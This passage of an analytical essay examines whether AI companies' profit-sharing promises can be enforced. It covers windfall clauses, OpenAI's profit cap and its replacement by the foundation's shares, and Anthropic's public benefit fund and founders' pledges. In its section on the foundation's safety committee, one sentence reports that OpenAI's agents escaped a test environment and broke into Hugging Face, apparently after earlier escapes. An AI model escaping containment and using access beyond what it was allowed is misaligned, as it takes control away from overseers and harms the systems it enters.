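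Drafters could try to fix the damages problem by having both sides declare in the contract that a windfall is a realistic prospect, so that the firm could not later call it speculation in court. But English courts do not enforce penalties, which are terms that punish a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. A judge could easily treat a term as a penalty if it made a company pay billions to a charity that would probably have received nothing had the company kept its promise. The parties could instead ask a panel of experts to value the lost chance, although the firm would want sceptics on the panel and would know more about its own systems than the panel did. A promise of shares might work better than a promise of cash, because courts more readily order a firm to hand over something that the other side cannot buy elsewhere. None of these fixes is certain to work.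 The firm and the distributor could also choose another country's law, but the rules on damages are similar across the common-law world.

Firms could also try to move their profits beyond the clause's reach. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, so moving money within the group would not reduce what it owes. Paying the profits out as dividends first would be unlawful, because a company has to allow for its debts before it pays shareholders. If the firm sold its AI to a company that had not signed the clause, the price would count as profit, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that shareholders would lose money if the firm accepted less than the full value.

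That last reply is the weakest, because it assumes that the buyer pays what the system is worth. A firm might sell the system before others realise its value, at a price that falls in the 0 or 1 per cent bracket. It could also swap the business for shares in the buyer and give them to its own shareholders, who would keep collecting profits that the clause no longer covered. A duty to act in good faith might prohibit a scheme like this. American law implies such a duty in contracts, but *England & Wales & Windfalls* describes English courts as traditionally hostile to such duties, and recommends writing specific prohibitions into the contract as well.

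The clause might also breach competition law. British law forbids firms to coordinate in ways that distort trade, and a regulator might treat a widely advertised, industry-wide clause as coordination because firms that sign have less money to spend on competing. The agreements would then be void, and the firms could face fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. *England & Wales & Windfalls* considers this reading a stretch, but still advises signatories not to publicise the clause loudly or urge rivals to join. Following this advice would undermine much of the proposal, since Bova and colleagues need every competitor to sign, and O'Keefe and colleagues hope that signatures will earn goodwill and set a norm.

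A firm that owed a large sum would also be among the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might outspend the distributor in court, find loopholes or bribe officials. They suggest that the contract require the firm to pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would give the firm an advantage in litigation, but they do not claim that this would be enough.

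### Taxing the windfall instead

A government does not need a company's agreement to tax it, so taxation avoids many of these problems. It also gives elected representatives control of the money. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded in their conference paper that "taxation might be overall preferable" to a private clause, and their longer report also supports public measures. A government could still tax a firm that had signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, perhaps with an independent body to judge whether a particular tax qualifies.

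Proponents defend the clause mainly on practical grounds. A few firms can agree to it without the political majority that a new tax needs, and a company that already has its windfall could spend heavily on lobbying against a tax. National taxes also mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, whereas a clause could send money to any country. If an American firm earned the windfall, American taxpayers would probably see most of the tax revenue, although the firm had exposed people everywhere to the risk.

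The argument about geography is the strongest of these, and it matters most if the payments are meant to answer for risk. The political argument is less comfortable because, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, if the clause merely replaces a tax the firm would have had to pay anyway, the firm gains a better reputation at no extra cost. Such a donation hardly counts as a sacrifice. The clause also shares out profits without giving the public any say over advanced AI, which stays under private control. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this but set the question of control aside.

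### After 2020

No AI company has announced that it has signed a windfall clause. Bova and colleagues recommended in 2021 that advocates work quickly to have one ready in case competition intensified. The series on the clause's legal viability was meant to cover seven jurisdictions, but its author shelved it in 2023 because of other research.

The ideas about distribution have lasted better than the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible distributors. A panel of experts would fund whatever projects improved human welfare most cheaply, a fund would apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, and a Windfall Trust would hold the money for every living person equally. A nonprofit organisation now uses the name Windfall Trust and works on ways to share AI's economic gains. The original trust comes closest to repayment, since it would pay everyone who had borne the risk,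 whether or not they were poor, but it could distribute only what someone had agreed to contribute. The 2020 sketch would also have allowed the trust to buy the firm or its assets, which would return some of the money to investors.

O'Keefe and colleagues also mentioned a variant that limits each investor's return and has the firm give away the excess, much like OpenAI's 2019 cap.

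## OpenAI's profit cap and the foundation's shares

OpenAI adopted a profit cap in March 2019, the year before O'Keefe and colleagues published their report, and dropped it in October 2025. The cap's history is the best evidence so far of what happens to a promise to share AI profits once large profits start to look plausible.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a for-profit partnership, controlled by the nonprofit, that could offer investors and employees a share of future profits. It called this a "capped-profit" company because each investor could receive at most a fixed multiple of its investment, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

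OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch explained that a $10 million investment would reach the cap after returning $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, and it negotiated them with each investor individually. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Sam Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was down to single digits.

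Accounts differ on the profit cap for Microsoft, the largest investor. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* puts it at 100 times, but Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the round with that cap. Fortune is probably right, since it got this from OpenAI when Microsoft invested. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps, so the public cannot work out how much investors had to receive before the nonprofit got anything.

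OpenAI described the cap as a step towards ensuring that most of the value it created would benefit everyone. The same announcement listed ways the technology could go wrong, including machines pursuing badly specified goals and people using AI systems maliciously, but OpenAI did not offer the profits as compensation for those dangers. Like the windfall clause, the cap would have paid out only if the business succeeded on an enormous scale.

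The promise looked firmer than most corporate promises. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its charter came before their returns, and only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts. But OpenAI also said that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

### What replaced it

In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional company without profit caps, according to Business Standard. That December, OpenAI proposed separating the nonprofit from the business entirely. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by advocates who had campaigned against the conversion, cites January 2025 reports that put the nonprofit's share at about $30 billion, when the company was raising money at a valuation of $340 billion.

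The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, objected to the separation. In May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control and also become a large shareholder. In September, board chair Bret Taylor said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit's future stake would be worth more than $100 billion.

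OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion, Microsoft received roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 per cent. All of them now own ordinary stock with no limit on its returns.

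The foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a price fixed in advance. The foundation will get extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17 per cent a year. It will get more shares the further the price has risen past that point. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but has not published the formula for the number of shares.

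Taylor announced the foundation's first spending commitment on the same day, in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The foundation would devote $25 billion to curing diseases and to what he called AI resilience, meaning technical work to maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks. He gave no deadline for spending the money.

### A toy comparison

Suppose investors put $10 billion into a company. Under the old arrangement, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, they are entitled to the first $1 trillion the company distributes, and the nonprofit receives everything after that. Under the new arrangement, a nonprofit that owns 26 per cent of the shares receives 26 cents of every dollar distributed from the start.

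| Total the company distributes | Nonprofit's money under the cap | Nonprofit's money with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If the total is V trillion dollars, the cap gives the nonprofit V − 1 trillion and the shares give it 0.26V trillion. The two are equal when V is 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Below about $1.35 trillion, the shares give the nonprofit more. Above that, the cap does, by a margin that grows with V.

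The toy case leaves out the warrant, which would pay something at a valuation of $10 trillion, far above OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion at the time of the deal. But to match the cap at that level, the warrant would have to raise the foundation's stake from 26 per cent to 90 per cent, and nobody has suggested that it is nearly that large.

The real caps were probably tighter than those in the toy case. The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated that investors could receive only about $272 billion in total before the nonprofit's share began. On that estimate, the nonprofit would get the same amount under the cap as from its shares if the company distributed about $368 billion. If the company distributed $500 billion, the nonprofit would get $228 billion under the cap and $130 billion from its shares.

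The value of the nonprofit's claim under the cap also depends on how uncertain the company's future is. Suppose everyone agrees that OpenAI's expected value is $500 billion, and that the investors' limit is $1 trillion. If the company is certain to distribute exactly $500 billion, the nonprofit's claim is worthless. If it has a 5 per cent chance of distributing $10 trillion and will otherwise distribute nothing, its expected value is still $500 billion, but the nonprofit's claim is worth 5 per cent of $9 trillion, or $450 billion. A 26 per cent stake is worth $130 billion either way. The price investors paid for OpenAI's shares is therefore not enough to work out how much the nonprofit gave up. That depends on how likely the extreme outcomes were, and OpenAI had raised money for years by telling people they were possible.

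### Was the nonprofit underpaid?

In a post called *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the deal cost the nonprofit more than $250 billion and thought one could make a plausible case for over $500 billion. He argued that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies in futures where its profits pass $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit had been entitled to most of the profits in those futures. He quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had said that if the company succeeded, all but a fraction of the value would go back to the world. Mowshowitz also thought Levine's estimate was too low, partly because OpenAI had raised more money since.

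Mowshowitz's larger figures are hard to defend. He first believed that the $500 billion valuation left out the nonprofit's share, but corrected the post and apologised after learning that it was included. A loss of more than $500 billion would exceed the price investors had put on the entire company, so it makes sense only if they had badly undervalued it. Even a loss of $250 billion implies that the nonprofit had owned more than three quarters of OpenAI's value. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports a more modest version of his argument, that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares. At the October price, the shortfall would then be $120 billion or more.

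Mowshowitz's better argument is that the need to attract new investors does not explain why OpenAI lifted the caps on money already invested, including Microsoft's. New investors may well have refused a cap, but OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to them alone. The threat that existing investors would demand their money back was also weak, because they had bought in when the company was worth less than $200 billion and would hardly have wanted a refund at $500 billion. In the deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, but OpenAI also committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

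In May 2025, before it had settled the terms of the deal, OpenAI told California's attorney general in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a petition from nonprofits and labour leaders rested on "serious misconceptions". After the deal, an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, defended the structure by comparing it to those of Patagonia and Change.org, and pointed out that the foundation's stake alone was worth almost as much as the whole of Anthropic. The comparison does not help OpenAI much because, as Mowshowitz noted, a nonprofit owns 98 per cent of Patagonia's shares and another owns all of Change.org's company. The size of the stake also does not show that the exchange was fair, since someone who sells a house for half its value may still receive a lot of money.

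OpenAI's formal answer is that the foundation will share in any growth and, with the warrant, is "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of the company's success. It adds that the board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Altman had given employees a different reason for dropping the cap in May 2025. He said the capped structure made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AI. If he was right that no company would dominate, profits above the cap had become less likely, and the nonprofit's claim on them was worth less than it had seemed.

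OpenAI's critics give too little weight to another reply, which is that the foundation can sell shares now, whereas under the cap the nonprofit received nothing until investors had received an enormous sum. Taylor said that the nonprofit had gained "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. If the payment is for bearing a risk, being able to sell now is an advantage, because money that arrives only after AI has made investors very rich is worthless to anyone whom AI kills first.

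In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain would not give a final verdict on the price. It said it would be pleased if the stake and warrant together came close to what the nonprofit could have expected under the old structure, which included a direct stake of about 2 per cent and the profits above the caps. If they did not, it said, the public had lost. The group could not tell which was the case because OpenAI had disclosed neither the caps nor the size of the warrant.

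A later tax filing, described below, values the foundation's rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. If the foundation still held 26 per cent of the company then, its stock and these rights together were equivalent to owning about 31 per cent, well short of half. On the public evidence, the nonprofit probably gave up more than it received, but nobody outside the negotiations can say by how much.

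### What the attorneys general required

The foundation's control of the company now rests on conditions that the two attorneys general set before agreeing not to object. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fuller list, which includes these terms:

- The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
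- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions and halt the release of a model, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, and within a year at least one more foundation director must serve on the foundation's board alone.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
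- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

These are real powers, although other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The terms protect the foundation's control much better than its financial interest. No clause fixes its stake at 26 per cent, sets the size of the warrant or obliges it to spend the $25 billion. The attorney general relied on information from OpenAI about the price, including its representation that the exchange was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. He made his consent conditional on that information being complete, and reserved his right to act if it was not. Delaware went a little further and hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company.

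If OpenAI breaks the California agreement, the state's attorney general can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and it binds only the two of them, so nobody else has a claim under it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Having a public official represent them is an improvement on the windfall clause, under which the public would depend on the organisation that receives the money. But people outside Delaware, such as a farmer in Kenya, have to rely on an official elected by Delaware's voters.

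The warrant creates a conflict with the foundation's safety powers. Not For Private Gain warns that a foundation which gains extra shares only if the price rises tenfold in 15 years has a reason to favour speed, and that this could influence its committee's decisions about releasing models. The concern is reasonable, but it also applies to the cap, under which the nonprofit earned nothing unless the business succeeded hugely and so had at least as strong an incentive to hope for extreme growth. The investors' incentives have changed more. An investor who had reached the cap would have had no financial reason to accept more danger for further growth, whereas every shareholder now gains from growth without limit.

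Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the first ten months and found some evidence that the foundation uses its powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for two models to be delayed and had met no resistance. Two months later, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The group does not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes, and it found no sign that the committee had its own staff. By September, OpenAI had not named the second director who would serve only on the foundation's board, which it had to do by late October. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was joining its board, but did not say whether he would also join the company's. California's wording requires a "current" director of the nonprofit,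 so it is unclear whether a newcomer would qualify.

### Musk's lawsuit

Kolter testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who helped finance OpenAI in its early years. Musk accused Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit's mission for profit. The day after the restructuring, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

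The case went to trial in federal court in California in the spring of 2026. By September it had not undone the restructuring, and the foundation still held its controlling shares. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objected that his description overlooks the foundation's duty to supervise the company.

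Musk is an odd advocate for the people at risk, since he runs a rival AI company and sued over what OpenAI's founders had promised when he was backing it. Someone who had never given OpenAI money could not easily bring such a case, however much danger the company put her in.

### What the foundation owns and gives

OpenAI had done little charitable work since it started its business. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI introduced its profit cap. In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million.

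The restructuring made OpenAI's foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on a tax filing the newspaper obtained. In the filing, the foundation reported that it had about $14 million at the start of 2025. At the end of the year it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI stock and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. Those rights are presumably the warrant, since *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the holdings as stock and warrants.

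The $167 billion total is probably out of date. Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, and later that year OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian report based on Reuters. The foundation's percentage may have fallen as the company issued new stock, in which case 26 per cent of the latest valuation would overstate the foundation's wealth.

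In 2025 the foundation gave away about $41 million, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. The comparison is unfair because the foundation acquired the stock only in late October. A fund for community organisations gave $40.5 million of the total to 208 nonprofits, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

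The 2026 figures are a better guide. In March the foundation promised at least $1 billion over the following year for research on diseases and on AI's effects on jobs and children's mental health, and for community programmes and AI resilience. It also hired people to run the work. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, IT之家 reports. It therefore appears to be keeping this promise ahead of schedule.

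The $1 billion is still only about 0.6 per cent of what the foundation owns. American private foundations must generally spend about 5 per cent of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on the 2025 figures, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation and the rule does not bind it. At this rate it would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion it committed in 2025, which is only about 15 per cent of its holdings. A new organisation needs time to hire staff and choose projects, and stock in a private company is harder to sell than stock in a public one. But Not For Private Gain points out that Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he believed this, he had reason to think that little time was left to pay people while they were still bearing the risk and the outcome was unknown.

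### A promise rewritten before it fell due

OpenAI never defaulted on the cap. Nothing was due to the nonprofit until investors had received their maximum returns, and in 2025 the company was still spending far more than it earned. Its directors exchanged the nonprofit's distant claim for shares, with the consent of two attorneys general. Because the nonprofit agreed to the new terms, OpenAI did not need to break a contract, as a firm that defaults on a windfall clause would.

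If the profits were to count as repayment, it matters who gave that agreement. In the cases of the hiker and the borrowed drug, the person who suffered the loss decides whether to accept less. Here the nonprofit's board decided on humanity's behalf, and all but one of its members also became directors of the company that gained from the change. Altman, who sits on both boards, reportedly took no equity, so this was not simply a case of directors enriching themselves. Still, people tied to the company that owed the repayment decided what was fair to the people owed it. The attorneys general were the closest thing humanity had to an independent representative. They improved the terms considerably, and the nonprofit ended up with control of the company's board and shares worth $130 billion, instead of the $30 billion first reported.

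The exchange could still have been sensible, since a trustee whose claim pays only in extreme futures may be right to swap it for one that also pays in ordinary futures. But the public cannot check whether the foundation got a good price, and the timing is discouraging. OpenAI made its promise early, as O'Keefe and colleagues advised, when giving up returns above 100 times an investment cost investors almost nothing. Once such returns looked possible, the investors wanted them back. An early promise of this sort is therefore likely to face the most pressure just before it becomes valuable.

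The new arrangement could be revised in the same way. OpenAI has already suggested that AI companies each give the federal government a 5 per cent stake, without saying whether its own contribution would come from the foundation's holdings. The foundation's directors could agree to exchange its shares or warrant, as they agreed to exchange the cap. General charity law would still apply, but the memorandum would require 21 days' notice only if the deal affected control of the company, its mission or the location of its headquarters.

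## Anthropic's public benefit fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic has promised to give away shares, but it has never capped its investors' returns, and no charity controls it as the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. It says it will put 5 per cent of its stock into a public benefit fund. It also matches the shares that employees give to charity, and its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Hürriyet Daily News reports that, by Anthropic's count, these commitments come to roughly a fifth of its shares.

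Those shares have had a public price since Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. According to SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The table gives the size of each promise at that price. The share counts for the fund and the match are TechCrunch's, as given in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, and the founders' total is from KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The percentages are based on 16.9 billion shares, the number in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026).

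| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit fund | almost 850 million | about $70 billion | 5% |
| Company's match of employees' gifts | more than 550 million | about $46 billion | about 3% |
| Founders' pledge | about 1.35 billion | $112 billion | about 8% |

Employees' own gifts, which TechCrunch estimated at $23 billion, bring the total to about 18 per cent, close to the fifth that Anthropic claims.

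### The fund

Anthropic announced its public benefit fund on 18 October 2026. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, by Sultan and Shah for Reuters, reported that the fund would start with 5 per cent of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could then add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The money could go to nonprofits, particular groups of people or efforts to help workers affected by AI. Anthropic ruled out using it for lobbying or political donations.

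The company did not disclose the baseline in October. UA.News reports that it is the listing price, so the first extra 2 per cent would become possible at $124.50 a share. The fund's maximum size depends on how one reads the rule. If Anthropic's value rises tenfold, the fund could hold 15 per cent if each step requires a 50 per cent rise from the step before (five steps), or 41 per cent if each step requires a rise of half the original price (eighteen steps). The published descriptions fit either reading, and both figures are maximums because the board can decline to add anything. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant, by contrast, does not depend on a board's discretion.

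It is unclear whether the fund has its first shares yet. UA.News says it has received them, but an Associated Press report carried by KSL after the listing says only that Anthropic plans to dedicate them. Neither mentions the result of the stockholder vote. The vote may not be much of an obstacle, because the founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven decide how to cast them. If the fund counts as a general matter and the vote takes place after the listing, four founders could approve it.

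Even after a fund receives its shares, the public gains nothing until the fund gives money away. If a company is worth $100 and has 100 shares, of which investors hold 95 and the company's own subsidiary holds 5, the investors still own everything, because they own the subsidiary through the company. Each of their shares is worth about $1.05. The investors lose $5, and somebody else gains it, only when the subsidiary sells its five shares for $1 each and gives the money away. The example supports the view of Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, who told Boston 25 News that the announcement was "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act now.

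### Why a company and not a charity

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also used a limited liability company for his philanthropy.

The fund has no minimum payout. Like the OpenAI Foundation, it is not subject to the 5 per cent payout rule for private foundations, which would have required it to spend roughly $3.5 billion a year.

The fund also has to disclose less than a foundation would. Foundations file public tax returns, one of which revealed the size of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings. Anthropic has said that it will report on the fund's activities, but Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told The New Indian Express (*From Carnegie to Claude*) that with this legal form "transparency is voluntary".

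Mittendorf says that a company like the fund can make payments to people that a charity could not. Charities can pay some individuals, and the nonprofit GiveDirectly already sends cash to poor households. But a charity would have more trouble paying people who are not poor, such as a well-paid programmer who has lost her job to AI, or paying every adult in a country.

Finally, Anthropic keeps control of the fund. Its directors decide what becomes of the money, whereas the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*, the *Wall Street Journal* noted that Anthropic has not published the documents that govern the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, adds that the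 founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Defenders of the form stress its flexibility. Katherina Rosqueta, who directs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says that such companies have much more freedom in how they use their money, and Anthropic argues that the pace of AI may call for bolder methods than it has used so far. The company gives up a tax advantage, since it can claim a deduction only when the shares reach a public charity. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he would not get too excited before seeing evidence of what the fund does. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of "playing games" by courting public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

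Flexibility is a good reason to avoid the rules on charities, but it does not explain why Anthropic has to own the fund. The company could have given the shares to an independent body that was just as free to pay individuals. It has already designed one independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose the company's directors. In October, Anthropic promised to publish details of the fund's governance in the following months, so it could still hand the decisions to outsiders.

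### The donation match

Anthropic's match for employees' share donations is older than the fund and has already cost the company money. When an employee donates vested shares, which she fully owns, to a charity of her choice, Anthropic adds new non-voting Class N shares. It gives one share for each share donated by employees whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, and three for each share donated by longer-serving employees. If someone who joined in 2023 donates 1,000 shares, the charity receives 4,000 in total, worth $332,000 at the listing price.

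In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match gifts that employees had made in August. According to Protos, the company settled the expense in October with about 28 million Class N shares. The $2 billion is twice what the OpenAI Foundation had approved in grants by early December, although charities cannot spend shares until they sell them. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching scheme.

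Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges that employees made before 30 September, about twenty times the number it handed over in October. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until the spring of 2027, KSL reports, so the largest gifts will come later, if employees keep their pledges. Some will go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity where the donor gives up the money permanently but can wait years before recommending who should receive it. The charities' gain therefore depends on Anthropic's share price and on how quickly the donors act.

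TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where donations do the most good. Money for safety research has a strong claim to count as repayment for risk, because it could reduce that risk. But organisations that study the dangers of Anthropic's models will gain when the company does if they hold its stock or hope to receive some. Wolfolds warns that nonprofits tend to reshape their programmes "toward where the money is". She was worried about neglected causes, but the same pressure could make a safety group slower to criticise its donors' employer.

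### The founders' pledge

Dario Amodei announced the founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay that warned about AI's dangers. He argued that people who grow rich from the technology have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, a Chinese-language article drawing on *Fortune*. His reason for the pledge was therefore economic disruption, not payment for exposing people to catastrophe.

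Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, including some stock options. At $83 a share, each holding is worth about $20 billion. A founder who fulfilled the pledge would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion.

Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' pledge as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. The founders have not set a date for the donations or named the recipients. They may give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other charitable vehicles, so a founder could fulfil the pledge by moving shares into their own foundation and then spend the money slowly. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government-backed savings programme for American children.

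A founder could also donate 98 per cent of their stock and still help to decide most stockholder votes. World Journal explains that founders keep their say over the special 50.1 per cent share as long as they hold at least 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they had when the company listed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the company's reason for the arrangement, that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If that is true, it makes sense for them to keep control. But the people at risk would then receive some of the founders' wealth without any say in how much risk to run.

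History gives reason to doubt that the founders will fulfill their pledges. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks AI donors' sense of peril and promise should make them more urgent. Andrew Carnegie, who wrote that a man who dies rich "dies disgraced", did give away most of his fortune. Anthropic's founders may well do the same, and it would be unfair to call a pledge broken when it is less than a year old, but their word is the only assurance that they will give the money.

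### Who could go to court

Anthropic's own employees have the strongest legal claim to enforce its promise to the public. According to Protos, Anthropic says in its matching plan that it "will donate" a share for each share a newer employee donates. An employee who gave up her stock in reliance on those words could probably sue if Anthropic refused to match her donation. Her charity might also have a claim, though a less certain one.

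Far fewer people could enforce the promise about the fund. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Only shareholders can sue over how its directors balance profit against its mission, and they must own 2 per cent of the stock or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth. Most shareholders have little reason to sue to make the company give more away, because the gift would come out of their own holdings. A charity that kept its matching shares might be an exception.

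The Long-Term Benefit Trust does not fill the gap, because it exists to serve a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, explains that the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but the public cannot. The fund also has no official to act for its beneficiaries, at least until it transfers shares to a charity, whereas Delaware's attorney general acts for the beneficiaries of the OpenAI Foundation.

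Nobody could enforce the founders' pledge. The legal exception for charitable pledges, on which O'Keefe and colleagues relied, would not help, because it requires a charity to have accepted the promise or acted on it. In *Helfenstein's Estate*, a Pennsylvania case from 1875, a man promised money to a charity's trustees in a written note and died before they accepted it. The court treated the note as an offer that his death had cancelled. This is one state's old law, but the founders' pledge is weaker than that note, since they have promised nothing to any particular charity and have said they may change their minds. Investors would also struggle to claim that the prospectus misled them, because it describes the pledge as revocable.

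The larger the promise, the less enforceable it is, with the match the smallest of the three and the founders' pledge the largest. The founders could make their pledge enforceable without anyone's permission by signing a binding agreement with a charity, even if it delayed delivery until they were free to transfer their shares.

### Other share pledges in 2026

The day after Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk pledged to give every American child one of his own shares in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, in 2027. The New Indian Express values the gift at about $10.5 billion, or roughly $145 per child. Musk criticised Anthropic's approach and recommended "giving the shares directly to the public". His plan identifies its recipients, which Anthropic's fund has not done, and needs no manager to decide who deserves the money. But it is less than a sixth of the fund's size and excludes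 everyone outside the United States.

In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay its returns directly to people. The proposal, reported by Boston 25 News, does not commit any of OpenAI's own shares. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

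Google, Meta and Microsoft have announced no comparable commitment of shares in connection with AI, and neither have leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Two older promises come close, though neither concerned the risks of AI. When Google listed in 2004, its founders said they intended to devote about 1 per cent of its equity and profits to philanthropy, and in 2015 Zuckerberg promised to give away 99 per cent of his Facebook shares during his lifetime.

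## Who bears the risk and who is promised a share

AI companies and their founders have said much more about the size of their pledges than about who will receive the money. Who should receive it, and how much, depends on why the builders owe the public anything. People might have a claim because they bore the risk, because they supplied the data and knowledge that AI companies use, because a great discovery belongs to everyone, or because they are in need.

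### Compensation for bearing the risk

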